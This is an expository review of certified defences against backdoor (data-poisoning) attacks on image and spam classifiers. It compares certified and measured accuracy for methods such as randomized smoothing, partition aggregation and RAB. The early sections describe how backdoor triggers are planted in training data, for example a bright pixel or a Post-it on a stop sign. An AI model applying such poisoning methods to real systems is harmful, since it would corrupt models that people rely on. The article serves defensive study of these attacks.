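# Certified lower bounds on backdoor robustness: how close they come to measured attack resistance, and how to test them

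## Backdoor attacks, certificates and the two accuracies being compared

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as the ten digits or the kinds of traffic sign. A training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers match the labels on a large set of example pictures, and the developers then check the model on separate test pictures. Because the model learns from the training examples, anyone who can alter some of them can influence its behavior. In a backdoor attack, the attacker alters part of the training data so that the model errs whenever an input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger, and otherwise works normally.

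*SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences published between 2018 and 2025. Many defences are supported only by experiments, in which the developers try a few attacks and report how well the model resists them. A smaller group comes with a mathematical proof that accuracy cannot fall below a stated figure while the attacker stays within stated limits. *RAB* (Weber, Xu and colleagues, 2020) provided the first benchmark of such proofs against backdoors, and new proof methods were still appearing in 2026, including *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy*. A defence with a proof has two accuracy figures, one proved and one measured in an actual attack, and the two can differ widely.

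### One attack from start to finish

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) gave an early demonstration of a backdoor attack on MNIST, a standard collection of small grey-scale images of handwritten digits. To make a model read sevens as ones, the attacker copies some training images of sevens, turns on a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner of each copy, labels the copies "1" and adds them to the training set. No ordinary image has a bright pixel in that corner. A model trained on the mixture still learns to recognise ordinary digits, but when the attacker lights the same pixel in a new image of a seven, the model classifies it as a "1".

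Gu and colleagues tried this for all 90 ordered pairs of digits. Their network without a backdoor classified 99.5% of test images correctly. Poisoning raised the error on clean images by at most 0.17 percentage points, and at most 0.09% of triggered images did not receive the attacker's chosen label. A developer who checked such a model only on clean images would find nothing wrong. The same method worked on street signs. With a trigger the size of a Post-it note, the models classified more than 90% of triggered stop signs as speed-limit signs. The researchers then stuck a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the model classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

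Gu and colleagues let the attacker control the training procedure as well as the data, and in some runs they had to change training settings to make the attack work. Most of the proofs discussed below assume an attacker who can change only the data. Gu and colleagues' attacker also relabelled the altered pictures, which makes this what Abad and colleagues call a "dirty-label" attack. In a "clean-label" attack, the altered pictures keep their correct labels, so checking the labels doesn't reveal the attack.

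Backdoor attacks are easy to confuse with ordinary poisoning and evasion. In ordinary poisoning, the attacker corrupts the training data but not the test inputs, so there is no trigger. In evasion, the attacker has no access to training and modifies the test picture, typically by adding faint noise computed to make a model trained on clean data misclassify it. A backdoor attacker changes both the training data and the test input, and designs the two changes to work together, so a proof that covers only one of them does not cover the combination. In *PECAN*, Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2023) used backdoor attacks to break some defences with valid proofs against ordinary poisoning and others with valid proofs against evasion.

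### Threat models, budgets and certificates

A proof of robustness needs an exact threat model, which is the set of changes to training data, labels and test inputs that the attacker is allowed to make. The budget is the size of this set. Zhang and colleagues allow the attacker to insert or delete a given number of training examples, with any content and any label, and to change a given number of features in the test input (for an image, a feature is a pixel value). Weber and colleagues instead limit the combined strength of the patterns that the attacker adds to the training images, where the strength of one pattern is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes. Faint noise over a whole image can fit within a limit on strength while exceeding any small limit on the number of changed pixels. Changing a single pixel from dark to fully bright can fit within a small limit on the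 number of changed pixels, but if pixel values run from 0 to 1, its strength is about 1, ten times the 0.1 that Weber and colleagues used in their experiments.

A certificate proves that a particular prediction stays the same under every change within the budget. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) describes it as a lower bound on the size of an attack that could change the prediction. Each test input has its own certified radius, which is the largest budget for which the certificate holds.

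Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and whose certified radius is at least as large as the budget. For example, if a model classifies 900 of 1,000 test images correctly, and 550 of those have a radius of ten or more, its certified accuracy at a budget of ten training examples is 55%. The other 350 correct predictions may also be safe, but the method did not prove it. The figure means little without its budget, since a larger budget can lower it but never raise it.

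Certified accuracy can be computed without running an attack. To measure accuracy under attack, experimenters poison the training set, train the defended model on it, add the trigger to the test images and calculate the share that the model still classifies correctly. Papers often call this share "empirical robust accuracy", but *Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki and Adibi, 2026) uses that term for the certified share.

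Many papers instead report the attack success rate, which is the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to the attacker's chosen class. This can differ from 100% minus the measured accuracy, because the model can misclassify a triggered input without choosing the attacker's class. For example, if the attacker wants a "1" and the model classifies the triggered seven as a "4", the model is wrong but the attack has failed. Usage also varies, and Zhang and colleagues count any input that the model classifies correctly without the trigger and wrongly with it, whatever the wrong class is.

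Some defended models can also abstain, returning no prediction, usually because they cannot certify one. Weber and colleagues' procedure abstains when the certified radius is smaller than the trigger's strength. An abstention does not count as a correct classification, so it lowers accuracy, but it does not add to the attack success rate. A model that abstained on nearly every input would be useless despite an attack success rate close to zero, so Zhang and colleagues report the abstention rate separately.

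### Where certificates come from

Most certificates in this field come from a vote among many predictions, arranged so that a small change to the data can alter only a few of them.

Randomized smoothing gets its votes by adding noise. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) developed it for evasion attacks in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. They make many copies of the test picture, add fresh random noise to each, run the classifier on all of them and take the most common answer. The noise is much larger than the changes the attacker may make, so the noisy copies of an altered picture look much like those of the original, and the vote cannot shift far. If the leading class is well ahead, no permitted change can overturn it. Weber and colleagues applied the idea to backdoors by adding noise to the entire training set. They produced 1,000 noisy versions of the MNIST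 training data, trained a model on each and let the models vote. More noise and a wider lead both give a larger radius, by a formula that a later section presents with their results. The method requires training all those models, and it loses some accuracy because noisy pictures are harder to learn from. Since a finite number of votes only estimates the true shares, the certificate holds only with high probability.

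Levine and Feizi's partition aggregation uses no added noise. It splits the training set into disjoint parts, using a rule that depends only on the example itself, then trains a separate model on each part and predicts the class with the most votes. Inserting or deleting one training example changes only one part, so it changes at most one vote. Suppose 70 of 100 models classify a test image as "7" and 30 as "1". If an attacker switches 19 votes from "7" to "1", "7" still wins by 51 to 49. Switching one more produces a tie, which goes to the smaller class number, so "1" wins. The certified radius is therefore 19 insertions or deletions, whatever the inserted examples look like. Overwriting an existing image counts as a deletion plus an insertion, so the same radius covers nine overwritten images. Levine and Feizi certified at least half of the MNIST test images against more than 500 insertions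 or deletions. On CIFAR-10, a harder collection of small colour photographs, the corresponding number was nine.

Those votes are cast on a clean test image, but a backdoor attacker also adds a trigger to the image. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) extends the guarantee to backdoors by assuming that the trigger alone, without any poisoned data, does not change the models' answers. Zhang and colleagues check this for each model instead, using an existing proof method for evasion attacks to try to prove that no permitted trigger can change the model's answer. Models that fail the check abstain, and the calculation counts their votes as lost to the attacker. If 10 of the 70 models and 5 of the 30 abstain, the secure count is 60 to 40 and the radius drops from 19 to 9. Some of the models that failed may still be immune to every permitted trigger,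 in which case the true radius is larger than the certified one.

### The inequality, and what it leaves open

Between the certified and the measured figure lies a third number that is usually unknown: worst-case accuracy, the accuracy left by the most damaging attack within the budget. The three stand in a fixed order:

certified accuracy ≤ worst-case accuracy ≤ measured accuracy under attack

The left half of the inequality holds because every input that counts towards certified accuracy stays correct under all permitted attacks, including the most damaging one. The right half is true by definition, since no permitted attack can leave less accuracy than the worst one. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, state the inequality in this form for evasion and use it to check their own certificates.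 On CIFAR-10 they certified 69.9%, 55.3% and 40.4% of images at one, two and three times a small attack budget. Accuracy under a standard set of strong attacks was 76.1%, 69.7% and 62.6%. Certified accuracy is lower each time, as the inequality requires, and the gap grows from about 6 points to 22.

The inequality is guaranteed only if both accuracies are for the same model, the same inputs and the same attack budget. For backdoors, the same model means the same defended training procedure with the same settings, because poisoning changes the trained model. Both percentages must also refer to one set of test images. Weber and colleagues, for instance, compute both on only those triggered images that fooled an undefended model. Finally, the attack must stay inside the threat model of the proof. If it does not, certified accuracy can exceed measured accuracy without any contradiction. For example,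 one network of Lai and colleagues has a certified accuracy of 70.6% under one measure of distance and a measured accuracy of 68.8% against an attack limited under a different measure.

The gap is measured accuracy under attack minus certified accuracy. With the worst case in the middle, it splits into two parts:

gap = (worst-case − certified) + (measured − worst-case)

The first bracket is the looseness of the proof. Certification methods are normally sound, meaning they never certify anything false, but few are complete, meaning they certify everything that is true. Cohen and colleagues describe the usual kind as conservative because it may fail to certify a prediction that no permitted change could alter. Each such failure adds to the looseness. The second bracket is the shortfall of the attack, which is the further damage a better attack within the same budget would have done. The shortfall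 is likely to be large when the experimenters reuse a stock trigger, and smaller when they use an adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defence.

Now take a defence with a certified accuracy of 55% and a measured accuracy of 80%. The gap is 25 points. Here are two possible worlds behind those figures:

| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Certified accuracy | 55% | 55% |
| Worst-case accuracy (unknown) | 58% | 78% |
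| Measured accuracy under attack | 80% | 80% |
| Looseness of the proof | 3 points | 23 points |
| Shortfall of the attack | 22 points | 2 points |

In world A, the proof is nearly exact and the attack in the experiment was too weak. Someone who deploys the model expecting 80% accuracy will lose another 22 points to a competent attacker. In world B, the attack was about as strong as the budget permits and the defence is good, but the proof certifies little of its robustness. The two cases call for opposite practical advice, yet a paper would report the same pair of numbers for both. The size of the gap doesn't distinguish them, because any gap above zero can be split in any proportion between a weak attack and a loose proof.

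A third result could distinguish the two worlds by moving one end of the gap. An attack within the budget that left 60% accuracy would rule out world B, and a tighter proof that certified 75% would rule out world A. Maleki and Adibi report such a case for evasion attacks on a small digit-reading network. A fast proof method certified 42% of the images, and a standard attack succeeded on 10%, so the worst-case accuracy could lie anywhere from 42% to 90%. A tighter proof method then certified 88% of the images on the same network at the same budget, so at least 46 points of the original 48-point gap came from the looseness of the first proof. The tighter method took about five and a half hours per image on average, for a network with a single hidden layer of 500 units.

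## Four readings of the gap between certified and measured accuracy

Researchers interpret the gap for backdoor defences in different ways. They seldom have a second proof or a stronger attack to show how much of it comes from a loose proof and how much from a weak attack. Some take certified accuracy as a fair estimate of real resistance and expect better proofs to close the gap. Others regard it as a guaranteed minimum, which measured accuracy should exceed. More cautious researchers hold that nobody can interpret the gap until someone has found the worst-case accuracy. Critics of certification object that its proofs cover the wrong attacks. Some researchers hold more than one of these views.

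### A fair estimate that better proofs will improve

Weber and colleagues call the gap in their experiments "reasonably small" and are "optimistic that future research can further close this gap". Better engineering had already raised certified accuracy, which gave them some grounds for optimism. Each of their voting models is trained on noisy images and classifies noise-free ones poorly, so they also added noise to the test image, in a pattern determined by the trained model's file. At small budgets, this raised certified accuracy on ImageNette, a set of larger photographs in ten classes, from about 20% to about 80%. This suggests that a low certified accuracy can reflect an immature method as much as a vulnerable model.

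Later methods have continued the trend. On three datasets, Zhang and colleagues certified a much larger share of inputs than BagFlip, the best earlier smoothing method.

Weber and colleagues use "reasonably small" to describe the difference between their own certified accuracy and the measured accuracy of other defences, which try to find and remove poisoned training images. The measured accuracy of one defence is not an upper bound on the certified accuracy of another, although they describe it as one. On MNIST, two of the three other defences had a measured accuracy below the certified accuracy of Weber and colleagues' method.

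Further progress may also be harder than the early gains suggest. Weber and colleagues proved that their bound is tight, so nobody can derive a larger radius from the noise level and vote shares alone. To certify more, researchers need models that vote more decisively or proofs that use more information about the models. Weber and colleagues also tried differentially private training, which limits the influence of any single training example, but it did not significantly improve certified accuracy.

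### A guarantee that measured accuracy should exceed

The clearest statement of this position comes from the neighbouring field of offline reinforcement learning, in which a program learns how to act from a fixed record of past actions and their numerical rewards. Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, proved a lower bound on the average total reward that the program will collect after an attacker has altered part of the record. When they corrupted the recorded rewards, the measured reward stayed well above the bound. They describe the bound as "a guarantee for the worst-case scenario" and therefore a conservative measure of robustness.

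A guaranteed minimum is wrong only if the outcome falls below it, so a measured result far above the certified bound is not evidence against the bound. Liu and colleagues' attackers either randomised the rewards or reversed their sign. Both strategies are simple, and there was no reason to expect either to do as much damage as the bound allows for.

Their experiments involved no triggers, so they provide reasoning but no backdoor data to support this position. The same reasoning would also justify a useless bound, since a certified accuracy of 0% is a valid guarantee that no attack can violate. Anyone who defends a wide gap this way still has to show that the certified minimum is high enough to be useful.

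Zhang and colleagues give a reason to distrust measured accuracy, writing that defences without proofs "can be bypassed by new unaccounted-for attacks". *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* (2020) reports that adaptive attacks had already bypassed most existing defences. *Pre-trained Encoders in Self-Supervised Learning Improve Secure and Privacy-preserving Supervised Learning* (2022) considers only certified defences because adaptive attacks so often break the others.

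Surveys of how researchers test their defences support this distrust. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022) counted around fifty defences against patch triggers, but only eleven that researchers had considered against semantic triggers, where an ordinary feature of the scene, such as a pair of sunglasses, activates the backdoor. Only about one defence in six had faced more than one kind of trigger. It also found that adaptive backdoor attacks tend to break the same few defences, so many of the others may be unbroken only because nobody has tried to break them. Three years later, Abad and colleagues warned of "a false sense of security". They found that about 58% of the defences in their review considered an adaptive attacker, and that most tests still used old, visible triggers.

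Most of this evidence concerns defences without certificates. A cleverer attack could just as easily lower the measured accuracy of a certified defence, but not below the certified figure if the attack stays within the certified budget.

### A range without a clear meaning until someone finds the worst case

If either a loose proof or a weak attack could explain the gap between certified and measured accuracy, it may be sensible to draw no conclusion from the two figures and look for the worst case directly. Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026) propose a way to do this in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, though they do not discuss the gap itself.

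After each training step, several existing proof methods calculate a range that must contain each of the model's parameters, whatever the attacker has done. To stay sound, they make the ranges wider than necessary, and the excess can grow until the final bound is what Sosnin and colleagues call "vacuous or overly conservative". On the group's own small test problems, the existing methods certified an accuracy of 0%.

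Sosnin and colleagues instead write the attacker's choices, every training step and the final test as one optimization problem. A solver then searches for the poisoned training set that does the most damage. As it runs, it tracks the damage done by the worst attack found so far and a proven limit that no attack can exceed. Someone could carry out the attack it found, and the limit is a valid certificate. When the two figures meet, they give the exact worst case, with no gap left by a loose proof or a weak attack.

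The search is informative even if it stops early. Suppose the solver has found an attack that leaves 70% accuracy and has proved that no attack can leave less than 64%. The worst case then lies between 64% and 70%, and a longer run would narrow that range from one end or the other. Sosnin and colleagues hope to use such results to find where the faster proof methods lose precision.

The obstacle is scale, as their experiments cover only linear models with at most 320 training examples. They explain how to include a trigger but did not run a backdoor experiment. For someone who has to choose a defence for a large image classifier today, this position offers little beyond advice to withhold judgement.

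### A valid proof about the wrong attacks

Other researchers accept the proofs but doubt that they matter much in practice. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020), a paper on new attacks, makes this argument. It grants that some backdoors resemble evasion attacks, in that one small pattern changes the model's answer on almost any picture. Such a backdoor cannot work if the model's predictions provably survive every small change to the picture. But the proof does not cover semantic triggers or physical ones, such as the Post-it note that Gu and colleagues stuck on a stop sign. It also fails when the attacker measures the size of a change differently from the defender.

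The paper adds that some small changes should change the answer. For example, a horizontal line at the top of a handwritten "1" can turn it into a "7", and a model that provably keeps answering "1" will then misclassify it.

Surveys have reached similar verdicts. *Backdoor Learning* (2020) judged certified defences "generally weaker" in practice than defences without proofs. It then counted only smoothing methods as certified, so its verdict does not extend to partition aggregation. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) finds "limited practical coverage for complex backdoors", also when discussing smoothing.

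Some of the critics build certificates themselves. *RPP* (2026) presents a certified method for detecting poisoned training examples, and says that earlier certified defences, including Weber and colleagues', guarantee robustness to small input perturbations "rather than backdoors". This is unfair to Weber and colleagues, whose certificate covers patterns planted in the training images. The criticism that the perturbations are small is stronger, because the triggers in their experiments were very faint.

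The harshest criticism comes from certification researchers who work mainly on evasion. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, warn that today's guarantees "may provide more security theater than actual security". They mainly argue that a certificate gives the distance to the nearest input that the model would classify differently. It does not show that the current answer is correct, and an input that an attacker has already altered can be certified for the wrong class. Certified accuracy avoids this problem in the laboratory because it counts only correct predictions, but a deployed model receives inputs without labels. Cullen and colleagues also fear that users who trust a certificate will drop other protections, even though the usual budgets leave out simple changes such as rotating the picture.

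That paper's four authors also worked on the reinforcement-learning certificate, where they defended a wide gap as natural. The two views are compatible, because a bound can be valid for its threat model and still offer little protection against an attacker who ignores that threat model.

Researchers who develop certificates have answered part of this criticism. Weber and colleagues concede that their certificates cover only triggers of limited strength, and suggest combining them with methods that detect poisoned data. Zhang and colleagues limit only the number of changed features, so a small patch falls within this limit regardless of its brightness or position. So does an attack on malware detectors that alters a few chosen features of a program. In their tests, the defence sharply reduced the success of both kinds of attack.

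The most recent reply, *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy*, agrees that some earlier backdoor certificates did not cover joint changes to the training data and the test input. It analyses the randomness in training and the noise added to the test image separately, then combines the results into one certificate. Because the parts are interchangeable, the method can handle more varied threat models, which the paper says "better capture the capabilities of real-world adversaries". The paper acknowledges that the method requires training many models and can reduce accuracy.

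These answers cover joint attacks and small patches, but not semantic triggers. A pair of sunglasses changes hundreds of pixels by large amounts, far exceeding any of these budgets for the test image.

### The questions on which the readings part

Four questions separate these positions, and each position needs different answers to them.

1. Are the two numbers comparable? Anyone who calls the gap small, treats certified accuracy as a minimum or hopes to find the worst case between the two figures relies on the inequality, and so needs the answer to be yes. The critics expect the answer to be no for many attacks, because the triggers lie outside the certified budget.

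2. How loose is the proof? Certified accuracy is a fair estimate only if the proof is nearly exact, or if further work can make it so. A guarantee remains valid however loose it is, although a very loose one is worthless. The case for suspending judgement rests on the answer being unknown for models of practical size. To the critics it matters little, since even an exact proof would cover only the attacks within its budget.

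3. How weak is the attack? Better proofs can raise certified accuracy only as far as the worst case. They will close the gap, as Weber and colleagues hope, only if the attacks in the experiments were already close to the strongest possible. Zhang and colleagues' distrust of measurement requires the opposite, that stronger attacks would do considerably more damage. For those who suspend judgement, this is the other half of what nobody yet knows. The critics need only show that attacks outside the budget work well.

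4. Does the certificate carry over to attacks used in practice? The critics need the answer to be no, so that a defence with high certified accuracy resists real triggers no better than one with low certified accuracy. Those who treat the figure as an estimate need it to be yes, even for triggers somewhat larger than the budget. Those who treat it as a guarantee need it to hold only within the budget. Finding the exact worst case would not settle the matter, because that figure also applies only to a stated budget.

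## The first comparison: three trigger patterns against randomized smoothing

Wang, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, showed that noise and voting could produce a backdoor certificate. They treated training and prediction as one function of the training images, the labels and the test image, and added noise to all three, leaving each value unchanged with probability 0.9. Using 100 black-and-white training images of ones and sevens and 10,000 small networks, they certified 36% of test images against an attacker who changes at most two pixels or labels in total. They judged the method's effectiveness limited. They ran no attack, so there is no measured accuracy to compare with the 36%. Weber and colleagues worked on larger problems and reported both certified and measured accuracy for the same defence.

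### From noisy training sets to a certified radius

Weber and colleagues call their method RAB. It starts from a training set that an attacker may already have poisoned.

1. Make many copies of the training set and add fresh random noise to every pixel of every image. The noise follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with standard deviation σ. The labels stay as they are.
2. Train one model on each copy.
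3. Compute a hash of each trained model's file, which is a number that depends only on the file's contents. Use the hash as the seed for generating one more noise pattern of the same strength, and store this pattern with the model.
4. To classify a test image, add each model's stored noise pattern to it, run the model on the result and count the votes.
5. From the counts, compute a lower bound pA on the leading class's true share of the vote and an upper bound pB on the runner-up's. The true share is the one that an unlimited number of models would give, and the bounds allow an error rate of 0.1%.
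6. Convert pA and pB into a radius. If it is at least as large as the trigger's strength, return the leading class, and otherwise abstain.

The hash keeps the noise on the test image fixed for each model. Drawing new noise for every prediction would add a second source of randomness and weaken the bound. Because the fixed noise depends only on the model's file, it counts as part of the model, and the proof only has to cover the noise in the training set.

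The radius is

R = σ / (2√r) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Here r is the number of training images that contain the trigger, and R is the trigger strength up to which the certificate holds. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. A share of 50% corresponds to 0, 69% to about 0.5, 84% to about 1 and 98% to about 2. Shares below 50% give negative values.

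The formula comes from treating the whole training set as a single point in a space with one dimension for every pixel of every image. Planting the same trigger in r images moves this point by a distance d, equal to √r times the trigger's strength. The noise turns the point into a cloud, and the attack shifts the cloud by the same distance. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result on telling two distributions apart, limits how much this shift can change the vote. On the bell-curve scale, the leading class can lose at most d/σ and the runner-up can gain at most the same amount, so the leader stays ahead as long as d/σ is less than half the distance between them. Replacing d with √r × R gives the formula.

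The radius shrinks as the attacker poisons more images. Within that radius, the certificate guarantees that the vote on the triggered image would have been the same if the training images had contained no trigger but kept the same labels.

### A worked example

For MNIST, Weber and colleagues use σ = 0.5 and a trigger strength of 0.1. If every vote not cast for the leading class goes to the runner-up, then pB = 1 − pA and the formula simplifies to R = σ × Φ⁻¹(pA) / √r. With these settings, the radius reaches 0.1 when Φ⁻¹(pA) is at least 0.2 × √r.

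With six poisoned images, Φ⁻¹(pA) must reach 0.49, so pA must be about 0.69. Allowing for sampling error, roughly 735 of 1,000 models have to agree. Many test images could plausibly reach that level of agreement.

With 6,000 poisoned images, Φ⁻¹(pA) would have to exceed 15, so the leading class would need all but about two parts in 10⁵⁴ of the vote. No feasible vote could establish this, since even a unanimous vote of 1,000 models only establishes a share of at least 99.3%, for which Φ⁻¹ is about 2.5.

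The 6,000 poisoned images are 10% of MNIST's 60,000 training images. Weber and colleagues also poisoned 10% of their MNIST training data, but that was only 60 images.

### The experiment

They could use so few images because they started with networks already trained on clean data and fine-tuned them, which means continuing the training on a small new set. The attacker could poison only this set, which contained 0.1% of the training images of MNIST and CIFAR-10 (60 and 50 images) and 1% of those of ImageNette (about a hundred). The attacker poisoned 10% of the set for MNIST and 5% for the other two, or about six images on MNIST, two or three on CIFAR-10 and five on ImageNette. Each vote involved 1,000 models on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 200 on ImageNette, with a σ of 0.5 on MNIST and 0.2 on the others.

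Weber and colleagues tested three triggers, each scaled to a strength of 0.1. One changed a single pixel in the middle of the image, another changed four pixels, and the third blended a fixed pattern of random noise into the whole image. The attacker wanted the model to classify every triggered image as "0" on MNIST, as an airplane on CIFAR-10 and as a tench (a fish) on ImageNette.

The noise reduced accuracy on clean images only slightly. In the one-pixel experiments, models trained with RAB classified 92.6% of clean images correctly on MNIST, 56.7% on CIFAR-10 and 91.6% on ImageNette, compared with 92.7%, 59.9% and 93.0% for models trained without it.

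Both accuracies cover only the triggered images that fooled an undefended model trained on the same poisoned data, so the undefended model scores 0% by construction.

The measured accuracies must come from the plain vote, without the final radius check. RAB's published procedure abstains on every image it cannot certify, which would leave only certified predictions and make the two accuracies equal. The gap between them is therefore the share of images on which the vote was right but its lead was too small to certify.

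| Data | Trigger | Certified accuracy | Measured accuracy | Gap (points) | Certified as a share of measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | One pixel | 23.5% | 41.2% | 17.7 | 57% |
| MNIST | Four pixels | 24.1% | 40.7% | 16.6 | 59% |
| MNIST | Blended | 23.1% | 39.6% | 16.5 | 58% |
| CIFAR-10 | One pixel | 24.5% | 42.9% | 18.4 | 57% |
| CIFAR-10 | Four pixels | 24.1% | 42.8% | 18.7 | 56% |
| CIFAR-10 | Blended | 24.1% | 42.8% | 18.7 | 56% |
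| ImageNette | One pixel | 15.9% | 38.6% | 22.7 | 41% |
| ImageNette | Four pixels | 12.6% | 38.4% | 25.8 | 33% |
| ImageNette | Blended | 9.2% | 29.9% | 20.7 | 31% |
| Spambase (nearest neighbours) | One feature | 36.4% | 54.6% | 18.2 | 67% |
| Spambase (nearest neighbours) | Four features | 33.3% | 50.0% | 16.7 | 67% |
| Spambase (nearest neighbours) | Blended | 41.7% | 58.3% | 16.6 | 72% |

The two identical rows for CIFAR-10 may contain a copying error, because an appendix gives 25.7% and 44.4% for the four-pixel trigger. The gap is 18.7 points with either set of figures.

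On MNIST and CIFAR-10, RAB certified a little over half of the triggered images that it classified correctly. On ImageNette, it certified between 31% and 41% of them. The percentage-point gaps between certified accuracy and accuracy on triggered images understate this difference. On ImageNette, the blended trigger has the smallest gap, 20.7 points, but the lowest ratio in the table, because both accuracies are low.

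### Nearest-neighbour models

The last three rows of the table concern a different kind of model, a nearest-neighbour classifier. This one stores its training examples and gives a new input the majority label of the three most similar ones. Weber and colleagues applied it to Spambase, a collection of 4,601 emails, each described by 57 numbers and labelled as spam or not.

This kind of model has no training phase, so they could calculate the vote shares exactly instead of estimating them from a sample of noisy copies. They grouped the distances between emails into 200 levels and computed the probability that each combination of neighbours would be the nearest after noise was added. Certifying one email took 2.5 seconds.

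RAB certified about two-thirds of the emails that it classified correctly, a higher ratio than for any of the image networks. This seems to be due more to the emails than to the exact calculation, even though exact calculation removes the safety margin for sampling error. Weber and colleagues also tested support vector machines, an older type of classifier, on Spambase using the ordinary certification method with sampled votes, and the ratio was again about two-thirds for all three triggers.

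The Spambase percentages may also rest on very few emails. The figures 58.3% and 41.7% match 7 and 5 out of 12, and 50.0% and 33.3% match 6 and 4 out of 12. If only about a dozen emails were scored for each trigger, the gap in each row is two emails.

### What scoring only successful attacks does to the figures

RAB's measured accuracy of 41.2% on MNIST covers only the triggered images that fooled an undefended model, so its accuracy on all triggered images could be much higher. Suppose the attack fools the undefended model on a tenth of all triggered images, and the defended model correctly classifies 41% of that tenth and 95% of the rest. The defended model's accuracy on all triggered images would then be about 90%.

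Weber and colleagues do not report what share of images they scored in their main experiment, but an appendix to a shorter version of the study lists one success rate for each attack, presumably against an undefended model. With 2% of the training data poisoned and a trigger strength of 0.1, the attacks succeeded on about 0.2% of triggered images on MNIST, 2% to 3% on ImageNet, and 13% to 14% on CIFAR-10 for the two triggers with legible figures. If the rates in the main experiment were similar, the published comparison covers a small minority of images.

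Some of these images may not be cases of a working backdoor. Weber and colleagues count an attack as successful when the model assigns the triggered image to the attacker's class, even if it would have done so without the trigger, and their undefended CIFAR-10 model misclassified about 40% of clean images.

The same appendix also reports accuracy on what appear to be all triggered images, for voting models trained with differential privacy, and the gaps between measured and certified accuracy are much smaller there. At the lower of two noise levels, measured accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 77% to 78%, and certified accuracy at a radius of 0.1 was 1 to 2 points lower. On ImageNet the difference was 5.5 to 7 points. For most images, the winning class leads the vote by a wide margin, so few correct predictions fail certification. Selecting the images on which the attack succeeded leaves mainly those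 with narrow margins, where a correct vote is more likely to fail certification.

The real gaps are probably larger than these, however. Some of the radii in the table reach 0.5, and with σ = 0.5 and 1,000 models, no vote could certify a trigger that strong in more than about six training images. The table therefore seems to use the combined strength of all the planted patterns. If so, a radius of 0.1 covers a single poisoned image, and the attacks in the experiment were stronger than those the certificates cover.

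Selection thus lowers both accuracies and probably widens the gap between them. Its one advantage is that easy images cannot hide a defence's failures. On MNIST, where the attack in the appendix hardly ever worked, even an undefended model would look robust if all triggered images were counted.

### Whether certified accuracy follows measured accuracy

Certified accuracy far below measured accuracy could still be useful if the two rose and fell together. Someone choosing between defences could then rank them by certified accuracy and expect roughly the same order under attack.

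The three triggers provide little evidence on this point. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, certified and measured accuracy barely change from one trigger to another. Over five runs by Weber and colleagues, measured accuracy on MNIST averaged 40.8%, 40.3% and 40.7% for the three triggers, with standard deviations of 0.7 to 0.9 points. Differences this small could be due to chance. The formula also gives no reason to expect large differences, because it depends on a trigger's strength and the number of poisoned images but not on the trigger's shape, and all three triggers had the same strength.

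On ImageNette the triggers did differ. Averaged over the five runs, measured accuracy was 38.6% for one pixel, 37.2% for four pixels and 28.7% for the blended trigger, and certified accuracy was 15.5%, 12.5% and 9.2%, respectively. The order is the same for both measures, but certified accuracy fell by about 3 points each time, while measured accuracy fell by less than 2 points and then by more than 8. Each trigger fooled the undefended model on its own set of images, so part of these differences may come from the images rather than the triggers.

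Comparisons between datasets are also difficult because the lead needed for a certificate depends on the settings. With the formula from the algorithm and pB = 1 − pA, the leading class needed a proven share of about 69% on MNIST, 76% to 81% on CIFAR-10 and 87% on ImageNette. (Weber and colleagues' definition of certified accuracy refers to the version of the formula without √r, which would lower all these thresholds.) ImageNette also had only 200 voting models, so more of each lead was lost to sampling error. These settings partly explain its low certified accuracy. For the one-pixel trigger, measured accuracy was only 2.6 points lower on ImageNette than on MNIST, while certified accuracy was 7.6 points lower.

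The appendices contain three more sets of results, each with three datasets and three triggers. One set has a different attack goal, called all-to-all, in which the trigger makes the model predict the class after the true one, so that a "3" becomes a "4". Another uses a nearest-neighbour classifier that compares images by features extracted by a neural network. The third uses support vector machines on Spambase, census records and descriptions of mushrooms. The last column below gives the correlation between certified and measured accuracy across the nine experiments in each set, calculated from the published figures. A correlation of 1 means that the points lie exactly on a rising line, and 0 means that there is no linear relation.

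| Models and attack | Certified accuracy | Measured accuracy | Certified as a share of measured | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural networks, one target class | 9.2–24.5% | 29.9–42.9% | 31–59% | 0.88 |
| Neural networks, all-to-all | 7.8–39.9% | 24.8–60.3% | 18–66% | 0.85 |
| Nearest neighbours on network features | 7.6–18.8% | 20.6–36.6% | 24–53% | 0.42 |
| Support vector machines | 17.1–33.3% | 42.2–55.9% | 34–68% | 0.0 |

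For the neural networks, the two accuracies generally rise and fall together. The correlations are weaker evidence than they appear, because results for different triggers on the same dataset tend to be close, so each correlation is based on little more than three independent points. Some of the correlation also comes from how the accuracies are calculated, since both use the same votes and every certified image is also correctly classified.

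When two cases are compared, the one with higher certified accuracy often has lower measured accuracy. In the all-to-all attack on ImageNette, measured accuracy was higher for the one-pixel trigger than for the four-pixel trigger (43.1% against 37.5%), but certified accuracy was less than half as high (7.8% against 18.7%). Among the support vector machines, the models for census records had the highest measured accuracy for every trigger but the lowest certified accuracy for two of the three.

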